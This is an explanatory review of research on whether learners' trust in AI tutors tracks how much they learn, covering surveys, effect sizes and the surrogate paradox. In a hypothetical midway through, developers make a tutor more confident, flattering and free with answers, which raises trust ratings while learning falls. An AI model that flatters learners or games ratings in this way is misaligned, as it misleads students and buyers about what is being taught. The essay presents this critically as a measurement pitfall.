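# Learners' trust in AI tutors and what they actually learn

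## AI tutors and how learning is measured

An AI tutor is a computer system that explains material to a learner, asks questions, sets practice or gives feedback. Most new ones run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An LLM learns from a vast amount of text how to reply to what someone types. Some tutors are products for schools, such as Khanmigo from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, but often students use a general chatbot as their tutor.

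The easiest way for developers and buyers to judge whether an AI tutor works is to give learners a one-minute survey asking whether they trust it, find it useful and feel they have learned something. Measuring what learners have actually learned takes a test, and usually a comparison group that didn't use the tutor. So developers and buyers often rely on ratings instead, and developers can also train the tutor to earn higher ratings. Whether this is wise depends on how closely ratings track learning, and judging that requires a fairly strict definition of "learning".

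### From hand-written rules to chatbots

*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) dates the first computer tutors in school classrooms to the late 1960s. Those programs broke a lesson into short segments, asked frequent questions and marked the answers at once. During the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built intelligent tutoring systems. These contain the concepts and rules that an expert in the subject uses, keep a running estimate of what each student knows, and choose hints and problems accordingly. If a student goes wrong on the third step of solving an equation, the system helps with that step, whereas the earlier programs would only have marked the final answer.

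Before LLMs, people had to write AI tutors by hand, subject by subject. These tutors worked well, according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), but they were slow and expensive to build. An LLM can now act as a fluent tutor with a single prompt.

The saving comes with less control over what the tutor reveals. In older systems, an expert decided what to reveal at each step, whereas an LLM composes each reply as it goes, and a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) scored 14,637 LLM replies to 203 students in a university AI course on a five-level scale of how much direct help each reply gave. More than 95 percent were rated "Explaining" or "Solving". Adak and colleagues note that a good tutor often asks a guiding question or points to the mistake instead.

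Developers can constrain how the model responds to learners. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) describe NUMI, a math practice platform they built for a school experiment. When a pupil asks for help getting started, NUMI's AI tutor responds with a two-option question about the first step. After a first mistake, it walks the pupil through the solution piece by piece. NUMI and a chatbot without such constraints are both AI tutors, but there is little reason to expect results for one to apply to the other.

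### Performance with help, and learning

In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as a fairly permanent change in what someone knows or can do that carries over to new situations. Performance is what an observer can see during practice or right after it, and it goes up and down for many reasons.

Performance during practice often doesn't match what has been learned. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day. One group found no food at the end for the first ten days and made many errors. When food appeared on day 11, these rats' errors dropped almost immediately to about the level of rats that had received food all along. They had been learning the maze without showing it. In people, performance can also overstate learning. Practicing the same thing repeatedly in one block usually looks good at the time, but spreading the practice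 out usually produces knowledge that lasts longer.

An AI tutor widens the gap between how well a learner appears to perform and what they have learned, because some of the visible work is the tutor's. Assisted performance is how well a learner does while the tutor is available. In an unaided test, the learner works without the tutor. The learning gain is the change in score from an unaided test before tutoring to a comparable one afterward.

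Some invented scores show how far these measures can diverge. Suppose two similar classes practice algebra, one with a tutor that gives only hints and the other with a tutor that shows the whole solution on request.

| | Hints only | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided test before | 45% | 45% |
| Practice, tutor on | 65% | 90% |
| Unaided test after | 60% | 52% |
| Learning gain | 15 points | 7 points |

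Switching from the tutor that gives hints to the one that shows solutions raises scores on assisted practice by 25 points but cuts the learning gain by more than half. Someone who looked only at the practice scores would therefore choose the tutor that shows solutions.

Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern in a randomized trial with nearly a thousand high school students. According to *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a study of how LLMs handle engineering mechanics problems, unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved scores on practice problems but reduced scores on a later exam, taken without it, by 17 percent. A version with teaching guardrails removed most of the harm. Oreopoulos and colleagues point out that the guarded version raised practice scores even more, yet produced no clear learning advantage over having no AI.

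Research on AI in education does not always distinguish between performing better on a task and learning. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) point to a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 69 earlier studies. It set out to measure "student learning" but reported a large improvement in "academic performance", which they think probably reflects immediate success on the task. They also cite a study in which undergraduates gave each other better feedback with AI assistance, but the improvement shrank once the assistance was removed.

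### Points, standard deviations and the choice of test

Suppose a class averages 50 percent on an unaided test, uses a tutor for a month, and then averages 62 percent. Its learning gain is 12 percentage points, but some of that comes from ordinary lessons. If a similar class without the tutor goes from 50 to 56 percent, the tutor's contribution is the difference between the two gains, 6 percentage points.

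Whether 6 points is a large effect depends on how much scores vary, which is measured by the standard deviation (SD). If the SD on this test is 20 points, the tutor's effect is 6 divided by 20, or 0.3 SD, which is enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. On a test with an SD of 12 points, the same 6 points would be 0.5 SD and would move that pupil to about the 69th. Percentage points are easier to picture, and *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutoring, uses them, but SDs make it possible to compare studies that used different tests.

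An effect size depends on which test produced it and what the comparison students were doing. Kulik and Fletcher pooled 50 evaluations of older intelligent tutoring systems and found a median effect of 0.66 SD, equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 75th percentile. The average effect was 0.73 SD on locally written tests, which tend to match what the tutor taught, but only 0.13 SD on standardized tests. In a review of college studies that they cite, students with a computer tutor scored 0.86 SD above students who got no instruction, 0.37 SD above students in conventional teaching, and 0.25 SD below students with a human tutor.

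Any test of what students learn from an AI tutor must at least be one they take without help. AEI's *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* describes a trial in which students took a handwritten exam in person, without devices. Students scored 0.15 SD higher if software had adapted the order of their practice.

Even an unaided test can overstate how much students learned from a tutor if they take it five minutes after the lesson. A delayed test comes days or weeks later, when learners have had time to forget. Oreopoulos and colleagues used one in an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. Each student practiced one of two math topics on NUMI during a class period. About a week later, they answered two questions on that topic and two on the other. The unpracticed topic is a baseline, because a student who is simply good at math should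 do well on both.

The experiment also tested a mastery rule, which required some students to get three answers in a row right before they could move on. Among students without the AI tutor, the rule raised the share who got three in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. A developer with only the practice data would have considered this a great success, but the rule made no detectable difference to what the students knew a week later.

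On the delayed question about the first exercise, 40.2 percent of students with both the mastery rule and the AI tutor answered correctly, compared with 37.0 percent of those with the mastery rule alone. If the AI tutor made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6.5 percent of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. But practice itself added only about 4 points on that exercise, so another 3 would not be trivial.

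A transfer test measures how learners do on something they have not practiced, such as a new kind of problem that draws on the same idea. Transfer is arguably the purpose of education, but it is harder to test. A trial by Google and Eedi Labs came fairly close by measuring how 165 students aged 13 to 15 did on later, more challenging topics. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* reports success rates of 66 percent after chatting with an AI tutor called LearnLM, 61 percent after a human tutor and 56 percent after pre-written hints. However, a human supervisor checked every LearnLM reply before the student saw it, so the result does not show what the model would achieve alone.

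### Three meanings of "trust tracks learning"

Stated trust is what a learner says, usually on a rating scale, about being willing to depend on the tutor. Someone who claims that trust tracks learning could have any of three questions in mind:

1. Do learners who trust a given tutor more learn more from it?
2. Do tutors that people trust more teach more?
3. If developers change a tutor so that people trust it more, do they learn more?

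The comparison between learners is enough for a teacher who wants to know which pupils need extra attention. A school choosing a product needs the comparison between tutors. Developers who train a tutor on its ratings need to know the effect of that training, and they can't infer it from a positive result in either comparison.

Consider two imaginary tutors, each with an equal number of more and less trusting learners.

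| Tutor | Learners | Average trust (1 to 7) | Average learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Less trusting half | 3 | 10 points |
| A | More trusting half | 5 | 16 points |
| B | Less trusting half | 5 | 4 points |
| B | More trusting half | 7 | 10 points |

With either tutor, learners who trust it more gain 6 points more than those who trust it less, perhaps because they are keener students. But learners trust Tutor B more than Tutor A, with average trust of 6 against 4, and gain much less from it, 7 points on average against 13. A researcher who pooled all the learners would find no relationship between trust and gains.

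Now suppose that, in a different pair of tutors, the one learners trust more also teaches them more. Tutor C has average trust of 4 and a learning gain of 7 points, while Tutor D has 6 and 13, because D makes fewer mistakes and learners notice. C's developers want ratings like D's, but eliminating mistakes is hard, so they make C sound more confident, give some praise and supply answers more readily. Average trust in C rises from 4 to 6, but its learning gain falls from 7 points to 4. The original comparison between C and D was accurate, but the developers could not use it to predict what would happen if they raised trust without improving the teaching.

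Medical statisticians know this problem well because they often use a surrogate, a quick measurement such as a blood test, in place of the outcome that patients care about. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the surrogate paradox as the case where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Neither a strong correlation between surrogate and outcome nor a known causal link between them rules this out. Some people may also be harmed even when the average result is good, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work on the share of individuals for whom a good surrogate result can mask harm.

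*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule out the paradox. For tutoring, they are that learners with higher trust tend to learn more, that the change to the tutor shifts trust upward across the whole range of ratings, and that, among learners who report the same trust, those with the changed tutor do at least as well as those with the old one. Tutor C fails the third condition. A student who gives the new, flattering version a 6 has learned less than a student who gave the old version a 6, and no number of ratings could reveal this without an unaided test.

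Raising trust could still help learning, because students get nothing from a tutor they ignore. In a two-year trial of Khanmigo, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), nearly every student tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. *One Click Away* estimates the benefit of being assigned to the program at 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, similar to that of Khan Academy practice without AI. If more trust led such students to ask for help and think about the reply, they might well learn more.

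Adak and colleagues conclude with a "conditional yes" that AI tutors can improve learning, depending on how the tutors teach, whether students engage, what the alternative is and when the test takes place. Of the 88 studies of LLM tutoring they coded, only 10 directly measured learning in people, and just one met their standard for transfer or delayed retention.

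## What a trust rating measures

Researchers usually measure trust in an AI tutor by having learners rate a few statements from 1 to 5 and averaging the answers. What the average means depends on how the researchers define trust. People who study trust in AI most often cite two definitions, both from papers unrelated to education.

### Trust as willingness and trust as attitude

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about managers and employees, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. A student who studies for an exam from a chatbot's explanations needs this kind of trust, because some of what they learn may be false. A student who checks every step against an answer key hardly needs it,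 because they have little at stake.

In this model, trust depends on a person's general readiness to trust and on how they see the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is specific to a domain, so a manager may trust an analyst with technical work but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the trusting person for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts. Mayer and colleagues use a mentor as an example. An employee may hesitate to confess mistakes to a capable, honest mentor who has no attachment to them, while a well-meaning mentor without ability could damage the employee's career.

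An AI tutor's ability includes both getting the physics right and teaching it, and a model can be much better at one than the other. Benevolence is harder to apply, since it is unclear whether software can wish anyone well. It makes more sense for a student to ask whether the company built the tutor to teach them or to keep them subscribed.

Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties that people see as acting with a will of their own. They point out that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, needed a definition that also covered autopilots and factory controllers, so they defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help you achieve your goals when the situation is uncertain and you are vulnerable.

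A person's willingness to act can change while their attitude stays the same. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares these two definitions of trust, describes people as weighing their attitude against the risk they perceive to decide what they intend to do. A student might have the same opinion of a tutor all term, but use it happily for ungraded practice and avoid it for a take-home exam. If a survey does not specify the situation, some students will answer with practice in mind and others with the exam in mind.

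Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) followed this advice by having university students rate their trust separately for tasks such as summarizing, coding and proofreading. A survey about an AI tutor could ask learners separately how much they trust it to check an answer, explain an idea and choose what to practice next.

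### What trust is easily confused with

Trust is a property of the learner, so it can stay the same when the tutor becomes less trustworthy. Suppose a company quietly replaces the model behind its tutor with a cheaper one that makes twice as many mistakes. Students surveyed the next morning will probably rate the tutor as they did before. Lee and See describe a more serious mismatch aboard the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. A later section covers calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how often the system is right.

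How much students trust a tutor can differ from how useful they find it. A student may trust a tutor's answers but have no use for them because they cover last year's syllabus. Another may find a chatbot very useful for finishing homework quickly while suspecting that some of its answers are wrong.

Satisfaction depends partly on whether learners get what they want. In *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor*, Happe, Fuchß and colleagues (2025) instructed their programming tutor never to give certain solutions, and some students were frustrated when it refused. A student can be annoyed by a refusal and still believe the tutor's explanations.

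Perceived learning is also different from trust. Someone who lets a tutor correct their French essay may trust every correction and still know that they have learned no French. If they catch the tutor in a mistake, they may trust it less but feel that working out the error taught them something. A later section covers whether perceived learning agrees with test scores.

Reliance is the hardest to separate from trust, because people often infer one from the other. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, and they argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite case, a learner who distrusts a chatbot but uses it constantly.

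Eight computer science graduate students each took part in an interview lasting 60 to 75 minutes. They compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering topics, one written by a person and one by an AI, and some of the explanations were deliberately wrong. At first the explanations had no labels. Later they had labels saying whether a person or an AI wrote them, and these were sometimes swapped. Each time, the students chose the explanation they preferred, rated their confidence and talked through their reasoning.

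The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors, who had experience and knew where people get stuck, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They trusted AI less but used it anyway. One student called it "terrible at math" but said it was the only option for someone stuck at 2 AM. Another reported using it "way more than I probably should" because nobody was there to judge.

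A single convincing case is enough to show that a student can use a chatbot every day without trusting it. Eight students can also suggest why this happens, but not how common it is. Pal and colleagues do not report how many of the eight fit the pattern. Even if all of them did and were a random sample of similar students, the true share could plausibly be as low as 63 percent, and they were in fact volunteers from class forums and referrals. The evidence on reliance is also self-reported, since nobody logged the students' use of AI or their visits to office hours. Testing the study's suggestion that trust and reliance may operate independently would require a much larger sample and a record of what students did.

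### What learners are asked, and what they can know

Some trust scales measure a general readiness to trust people rather than trust in a particular tutor. Mayer and colleagues quote an item from a widely used 1967 scale by the psychologist Julian Rotter: "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises." A student's answer may help explain why they give every tutor a high rating, but it can't help anyone choose between tutors.

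Newer scales usually name the system. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) gave students a programming task with a chatbot and then measured their trust with four items: how reliable its advice was, how trustworthy its explanations were, how dependable its recommendations were and how helpful it was in solving problems. A separate satisfaction scale covered how helpful its recommendations were, how clear its explanations were, how appropriate its responses were and how good its assistance was overall. Both scales include helpfulness, so a student who found the chatbot helpful will tend to score high on both. Part of any correlation between trust and satisfaction would come from asking nearly the same question twice. Some scales are longer, such as the 12-item Human-Computer Trust Scale that *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) gave to Chinese middle-school students.

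Many education researchers use the technology acceptance model, which Davis (1985) developed in a doctoral thesis at MIT. Davis wanted to explain why people accept or reject computer systems at work, and to let designers test whether people would accept a new system before it was installed. The model's main scales measure perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) reports two studies in which ease of use correlated 0.45 with current use and 0.59 with expected future use, and usefulness correlated more strongly with both.

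This is decent evidence that the scales help predict whether people will use a program, which is what Davis designed them for. A school worried that students will ignore a new tutor could reasonably use them. But perceived usefulness is the belief that a system will improve one's performance, and for a student, performing better is not the same as learning more. Pitts and Motamedi (2026) note in *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* that students may value help that simplifies their work without engaging with the reasoning behind it.

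Happe and colleagues published the full wording of their acceptance items, along with ratings from seven learners who had used the programming tutor for 30 to 45 minutes. Little can be learned about the tutor from seven learners, but the items are useful as examples because they differ a lot in what a learner must know to answer them.

| Item | Scale | Learners' mean (1 to 5) | What a learner needs to know |
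|---|---|---|---|
| "I find the AI tutor easy to use overall." | Ease of use | 4.71 | Their own experience |
| "The AI tutor responded reliably to my inputs." | Usefulness | 3.71 | Whether sensible replies came each time and, on a stricter reading, whether they were right |
| "The AI tutor helped me understand the topics more easily." | Usefulness | 3.71 | How well they would have understood without it |
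| "If I had access to this AI tutor, I predict I would use it." | Intention to use | 3.71 | Their own future behavior |

Learners are the best authority on whether a tutor is easy to use. They can also report whether it was patient, whether it contradicted the textbook and whether an explanation cleared up their confusion. They are much less able to judge whether the explanation was correct, because that requires knowledge they are still acquiring, and a wrong explanation can clear up confusion too. They also cannot observe how much they would have learned from a different tutor or how much they will remember next month.

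The labels on the scales can hide these differences. The usefulness scale here includes an item about reliable responses, which would fit in a trust scale, and one about understanding topics, which is close to perceived learning. A researcher who reports that trust predicts usefulness may therefore be correlating two scales that each measure a mix of the same things.

### Why trust "predicts" benefits in surveys

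Survey researchers often report that trust predicts a good outcome. Pitts and Motamedi surveyed 229 students and found that trust was linked to the intention to use chatbots for learning, but only indirectly, through students' other opinions of chatbots. Their model accounted for 70.2 percent of the variation in intention. *Psychological Factors Influencing University Students' Trust in AI-Based Learning Assistants* (Dagtekin and Erkalkan, 2025) reviews research in which students who rated an AI assistant as competent and useful also reported more trust, more support for their learning and a stronger intention to keep using it.

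"Predicts" is a statistical term here, meaning that students who gave higher answers to one set of questions tended to give higher answers to another, often on the same form within a few minutes. A student who is in a good mood, likes technology or wants to please the researcher may rate everything a little higher. Others tick "agree" out of habit. Researchers call the resulting distortion shared-method bias.

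General goodwill alone can produce a substantial correlation between ratings of trust and perceived learning. Suppose goodwill accounts for half the variation in each rating. The other half of the variation in trust ratings comes from students' specific opinions of the tutor's reliability, and the other half in perceived learning comes from their specific sense of having learned. Even if these specific opinions are unrelated, the two ratings will correlate at 0.5. Surveying ten times as many students would only estimate that misleading correlation more precisely. Measuring learning with an unaided test would largely avoid the problem, because students can't raise their test scores by giving favorable answers.

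*Factors influencing medical students' adoption of AI educational agents* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of medical students in Wuhan. The students watched a 20-minute video on a new AI platform, talked to a virtual teaching assistant and a virtual patient, and immediately filled in a 28-item questionnaire. The 155 valid responses gave scores on nine scales, and every pair correlated between 0.78 and 0.92.

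Students' trust in the AI correlated at 0.87 with their ratings of "facilitating conditions", such as suitable devices, a stable network and technical help. Both ratings probably reflect mostly how students felt about the session or how they fill in forms. Otherwise, it is hard to see why their views of their internet connection would follow their trust in an AI's medical knowledge so closely.

Scores for perceived risk also rose with trust, with a correlation of 0.83. Zhao and colleagues state in their methods section that a higher score means more perceived risk, which would imply that students who saw more danger in the AI trusted it more. In the discussion, they state that a higher score means less perceived risk. The one risk item they quote doesn't show which is correct. Students rated whether they would question the AI's overall reliability if it gave wrong feedback at a critical step,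 and a sensible person might agree with that however much they trusted the AI.

The ease-of-use scale fails a standard check for whether scales measure different things, although Zhao and colleagues also report that all their scales passed. To pass, a scale's figure on the check must be higher than its correlation with any other scale. The figure for ease of use is 0.839, but its correlation with trust is 0.883. The study's model accounts for 85 percent of the variation in students' intention to use the AI, but when scales are this strongly correlated, almost any of them would predict almost any other.

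Some of the correlation in such surveys is surely real. A student who has repeatedly found a tutor to be right has good reason both to trust it and to find it useful. But a survey taken at one sitting can't separate this effect from goodwill, or show whether trust led to the sense of benefit or the other way around.

### A path diagram without a test score

Acceptance studies usually present their results as a path diagram, in which arrows connect the scales and a number on each arrow gives the strength of the link. *Trust, ethical, and learning impact of artificial intelligence feedback in English education* (Binjwair and Alsaleh, 2026) surveyed 255 students learning English in Saudi Arabia and estimated the strength of six links.

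| From | To | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Trust | −0.75 |
| Trust | Engagement with feedback | 0.78 |
| Engagement with feedback | Perceived usefulness | 0.76 |
| Clarity of feedback | Perceived usefulness | 0.18 |
| Engagement with feedback | Readiness for future AI training | 0.54 |
| Perceived usefulness | Readiness for future AI training | 0.22 |

Students who worried more about issues such as bias and privacy trusted AI feedback less. A student one standard deviation higher on trust tended to be 0.78 standard deviations higher on engagement (paying attention to feedback, reflecting on it and applying it). More engaged students found the feedback more useful and felt readier for further training with it. A reader could easily take the diagram to show that trust leads, through engagement, to better English.

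All six scales consist of students' ratings. Even engagement, which sounds like behavior, was self-reported. Of the 255 students, 174 had never received AI feedback on their academic work. Many had used AI tools for other academic purposes, but their answers about engaging with feedback must have been partly hypothetical. Binjwair and Alsaleh defend this approach by saying that researchers widely accept perception-based measures even where direct experience is limited.

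The paper's conceptual diagram has arrows leading to revision behavior and learning outcomes. The estimated diagram omits both and ends with readiness for future training, so its numbers would be the same even if none of the 255 students' English had improved. To measure the missing outcomes, the researchers would have needed drafts showing what students did with the feedback, and an unaided writing test before and after. They could then have added an arrow from trust or engagement to the learning gain. It might have been positive if trusting students thought harder about their corrections, or negative if they accepted the corrections without thinking.

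Binjwair and Alsaleh acknowledge that their data are self-reported and can't establish causes. They still recommend building trust to maximize the educational impact of AI feedback, though they did not measure that impact.

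## Whether learners who trust a tutor more learn more

A few researchers have gone beyond acceptance surveys and compared people's trust in an AI with a score that doesn't depend on their opinions. They found correlations ranging from roughly zero to clearly negative. But most of them scored students while the AI was still helping, so they measured assisted performance rather than learning. The study that came closest to measuring learning found almost no correlation, but only a third of its participants had used the AI to learn anything relevant.

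### Lost trust and accuracy in a small experiment

*User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* (Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy, 2026) reports an experiment with 31 graduate students at Purdue University. The students answered verbal reasoning questions like those in the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. They did four questions alone and then 16 with researchers sending scripted replies, which the students believed came from an AI chatbot.

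The replies came in four styles: short bullet points with ticks and crosses, explanations several paragraphs long, lists that put the most relevant point last, and vague hints. Every student saw all four, so the chatbot was inconsistent by design. Students then rated how much any inconsistencies had affected their trust in the information and how badly the inconsistencies had affected their learning experience.

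Students who reported more damage to their trust also tended to report more harm to their learning, with a correlation of 0.529. But reported damage to trust had a correlation of only 0.125 with the share of the 16 questions they answered correctly, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about half the time (p = .503). Srinivasaprasad and colleagues conclude that the students' objective performance was unaffected.

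Thirty-one people are too few to support that conclusion. A standard method for estimating the uncertainty in a correlation converts it to a scale on which errors are roughly symmetrical. On that scale, 0.125 becomes 0.126, with a standard error of 1/√(31 − 3), or 0.189. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.24 to 0.46. So students who lost more trust may have done considerably better on the questions, somewhat worse, or about the same. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time.

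Even with a larger sample, this study could not have measured learning, because students had the chatbot for all 16 questions and took no test without it afterwards. The ticks and crosses marked which answer options were right, so a student could do well on those questions without learning anything.

The single question about trust is also a problem, because it measures whether inconsistencies damaged students' trust in the chatbot, not how much they trusted it. A student who always trusted it completely and one who never trusted it could both truthfully answer that inconsistencies had no effect. Most students rarely noticed any inconsistencies. The 0.529 correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because both questions are about the effects of inconsistencies and students answered them in the same survey.

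### A semester with a cybersecurity tutor

*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 309 students through a 15-week university cybersecurity course. Most of the grade came from practical challenges, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable website to find a hidden string of text. Students could ask for help from a tutor built on GPT-4o and instructed to guide them without giving direct answers, and they sent it 142,526 messages.

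Of the 293 students in the survey analysis, 40.6 percent agreed that they could trust the tutor's information, and 55.6 percent agreed that the tutor helped them understand concepts. So at least 15 percent found it helpful without agreeing that they could trust its information.

Tompkins and colleagues sorted the students' conversations into three styles. Short conversations had at most three messages from the student. In longer "Reactive" conversations, students tended to paste in code and error messages and wait for the tutor to find the problem. In "Proactive" ones, they asked specific questions and solved more of the problem themselves. Students completed the challenge in 94.6 percent of Short conversations, 90.7 percent of Proactive ones and 87.5 percent of Reactive ones. Short conversations probably did best because students with one small question left were already close to finishing.

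Students who leaned more toward the Proactive style trusted the tutor less, with a correlation of −0.23. Their ratings of its usefulness were not clearly related to style. These findings do not establish that less trusting students completed more challenges, even though the Proactive style was the more successful of the two longer styles.

That doesn't follow, because two weak correlations barely constrain the third. Suppose a student's share of Proactive conversations correlates at 0.2 with the share of challenges they complete. The share of Proactive conversations correlates at −0.23 with trust, so the correlation between trust and completion could still be anywhere from about −1 to 0.9.

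The advantage of the Proactive style was also small. Among a single student's own conversations, Proactive ones ended in success only about 1.3 percentage points more often than Reactive ones, on average. Students who used the Proactive style in half of their long conversations were about 3.1 points more likely to complete a challenge than students who used it in a quarter. Some of the difference between styles therefore comes from which students use them. Tompkins and colleagues add that completing a challenge does not necessarily mean learning from it, and the tutor was available throughout.

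### A proficiency measure without a test

The findings of Liu and Zhou (2026), in *AI-assisted task-based language learning and English proficiency*, seem more favorable to trust. They surveyed 412 undergraduates at four Chinese universities and concluded that AI-assisted study improves English proficiency more when students trust AI more.

However, students rated their own English proficiency, using five statements such as "I can effectively express my ideas in English during academic activities." On the same paper questionnaire, they rated how much AI-supported study they experienced and how much they trusted AI tools. Trust correlated at 0.53 with self-rated proficiency, but as with the acceptance surveys, general goodwill or confidence could account for much of that correlation.

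The strengthening effect is small even if the self-ratings are accurate. The link between AI-assisted study and self-rated proficiency grew by 0.057 for each additional SD of trust, so it differs by about 0.11 between a student one SD below average in trust and a student one SD above. A student who likes AI tools and uses them often might simply give them credit for better English. Liu and Zhou would have needed to test students' English to find out whether it had improved more among those who trusted AI more.

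### Larger studies with objective scores

*Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026) reports the largest correlation between trust and an objective score, and it is negative (−0.38). In the study, 432 undergraduates predicted the output of 14 short Python programs. An AI assistant gave a recommendation and an explanation for each program, and students could ask it follow-up questions. At the end, students rated their trust in the assistant on four items. Those who trusted it more tended to get fewer answers right.

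The researchers deliberately made six of the 14 recommendations wrong, which largely explains the negative correlation. A student who followed every recommendation would get eight right, or 57 percent, and do worse than a student who ignored the assistant and could solve 70 percent alone. If only one recommendation were wrong, the first student would score 93 percent and do better than the second. Trust might then correlate positively with accuracy, even if neither student had learned any more Python. The −0.38 correlation is good evidence that trusting students do worse with an assistant that is wrong 43 percent of the time, but the finding can't be applied to a tutor that is usually right.

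Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, came closer to measuring learning. They recruited 375 adults who believed at least one popular myth about psychology, such as that people use only 10 percent of their brains. Participants rated their belief in 16 myths from 0 to 100, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group discussed their most strongly held myth with an AI that tried to correct it. Another read a textbook-style passage about their myth, and the third chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone then rated the myths again without the AI's help.

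Participants rated their trust in generative AI on a single item afterwards, and this rating correlated at 0.04 with how far their belief in the myth fell. After adjusting for the activity, familiarity with AI and how often people used it, Corbett and Tangen found that each additional point of trust on the seven-point scale was associated with a further drop of 2.13 points in belief. The 95 percent interval ran from −0.22 to 4.49, which is compatible with no relationship or a modest positive one.

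With 375 people, the 0.04 is a fairly precise estimate, but it is calculated across all three groups, and only a third of the participants had an AI tutor correct their myth. There is no obvious reason why trust in AI should have mattered for those who read the passage. Including the other two groups could therefore make a real relationship among people who learned from the AI look weaker. The outcome is also a rating of belief, so it measures whether people changed their minds about one claim, not whether they could explain or apply the evidence.

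The table shows these results alongside those of *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, an earlier study of 50 students that served as a pilot for the experiment by Pitts and colleagues. The 95 percent intervals are calculated from the correlations and sample sizes using the method above.

| Study | Sample | Trust measure | Outcome | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasaprasad and colleagues | 31 graduate students | One item on damage to trust | Accuracy with the chatbot | 0.125 (−0.24 to 0.46); a positive figure means less trust, higher accuracy |
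| Pitts and colleagues | 432 undergraduates | Four items, after the task | Accuracy with an assistant that was often wrong | −0.38 (−0.46 to −0.30) |
| *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* | 50 undergraduates | Four items, after the task | Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice | −0.30 (−0.54 to −0.03) |
| Corbett and Tangen | 375 adults | One item on generative AI | Fall in belief in a myth | 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.14) |
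| Tompkins and colleagues | 289 students | One item, end of semester | Share of long conversations that were Proactive | −0.23 (−0.34 to −0.12) |
| Liu and Zhou | 412 undergraduates | Five items | Self-rated English | 0.53 (0.46 to 0.60) |

The only large positive correlation between trust and learning comes from students grading themselves. None of the other correlations comes from testing students unaided before and after they all used the same AI tutor.

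Some studies measure both trust and learning but report them separately. In *Effectiveness and students' perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education*, a study from Sri Lanka, students' median score on a knowledge test rose from 4 to 7. Their average trust in the AI's accuracy was 3.27 out of 5, the lowest of the survey's five ratings. The group learned during AI-assisted study while trusting the AI only moderately, but these averages don't show whether the students who trusted it more learned more. *Decoding AI Tutor Effects for Educational Measurement* (Yang and Gulbahar, 2026) relates early behavior to later performance and trust, but its students were simulated, so their trust depends on the rules of the simulation.

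### Why trust and scores might be correlated

Even in a large study with a good test, a correlation between trust and final scores would be hard to interpret. Prior ability is probably the most obvious complication. Suppose strong students score 70 percent before tutoring and 80 percent after it, while weak students go from 40 to 50. The strong students notice more of the tutor's mistakes and rate their trust at 3, while the weak students rate it at 5. Trust then has a strong negative correlation with final scores, even though everyone gained 10 points. If the strong students were the more trusting ones, the correlation would be positive, even though trust still made no difference to how much anyone learned.

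Using learning gains instead of final scores fixes the problem in this example, but gains can mislead too. People who get an unusually extreme result the first time tend to get a more ordinary one the next time. Corbett and Tangen identified the myth each participant believed most strongly. Among participants who only chatted about unrelated topics, average belief in that myth fell from 89 to 75 over two months, even though nobody in the study had corrected it. Similarly, a student who has a bad day on the first test will seem to have learned a lot by the second. If students who do badly at first also tend to trust the tutor more, students who trust it more will appear to learn more.

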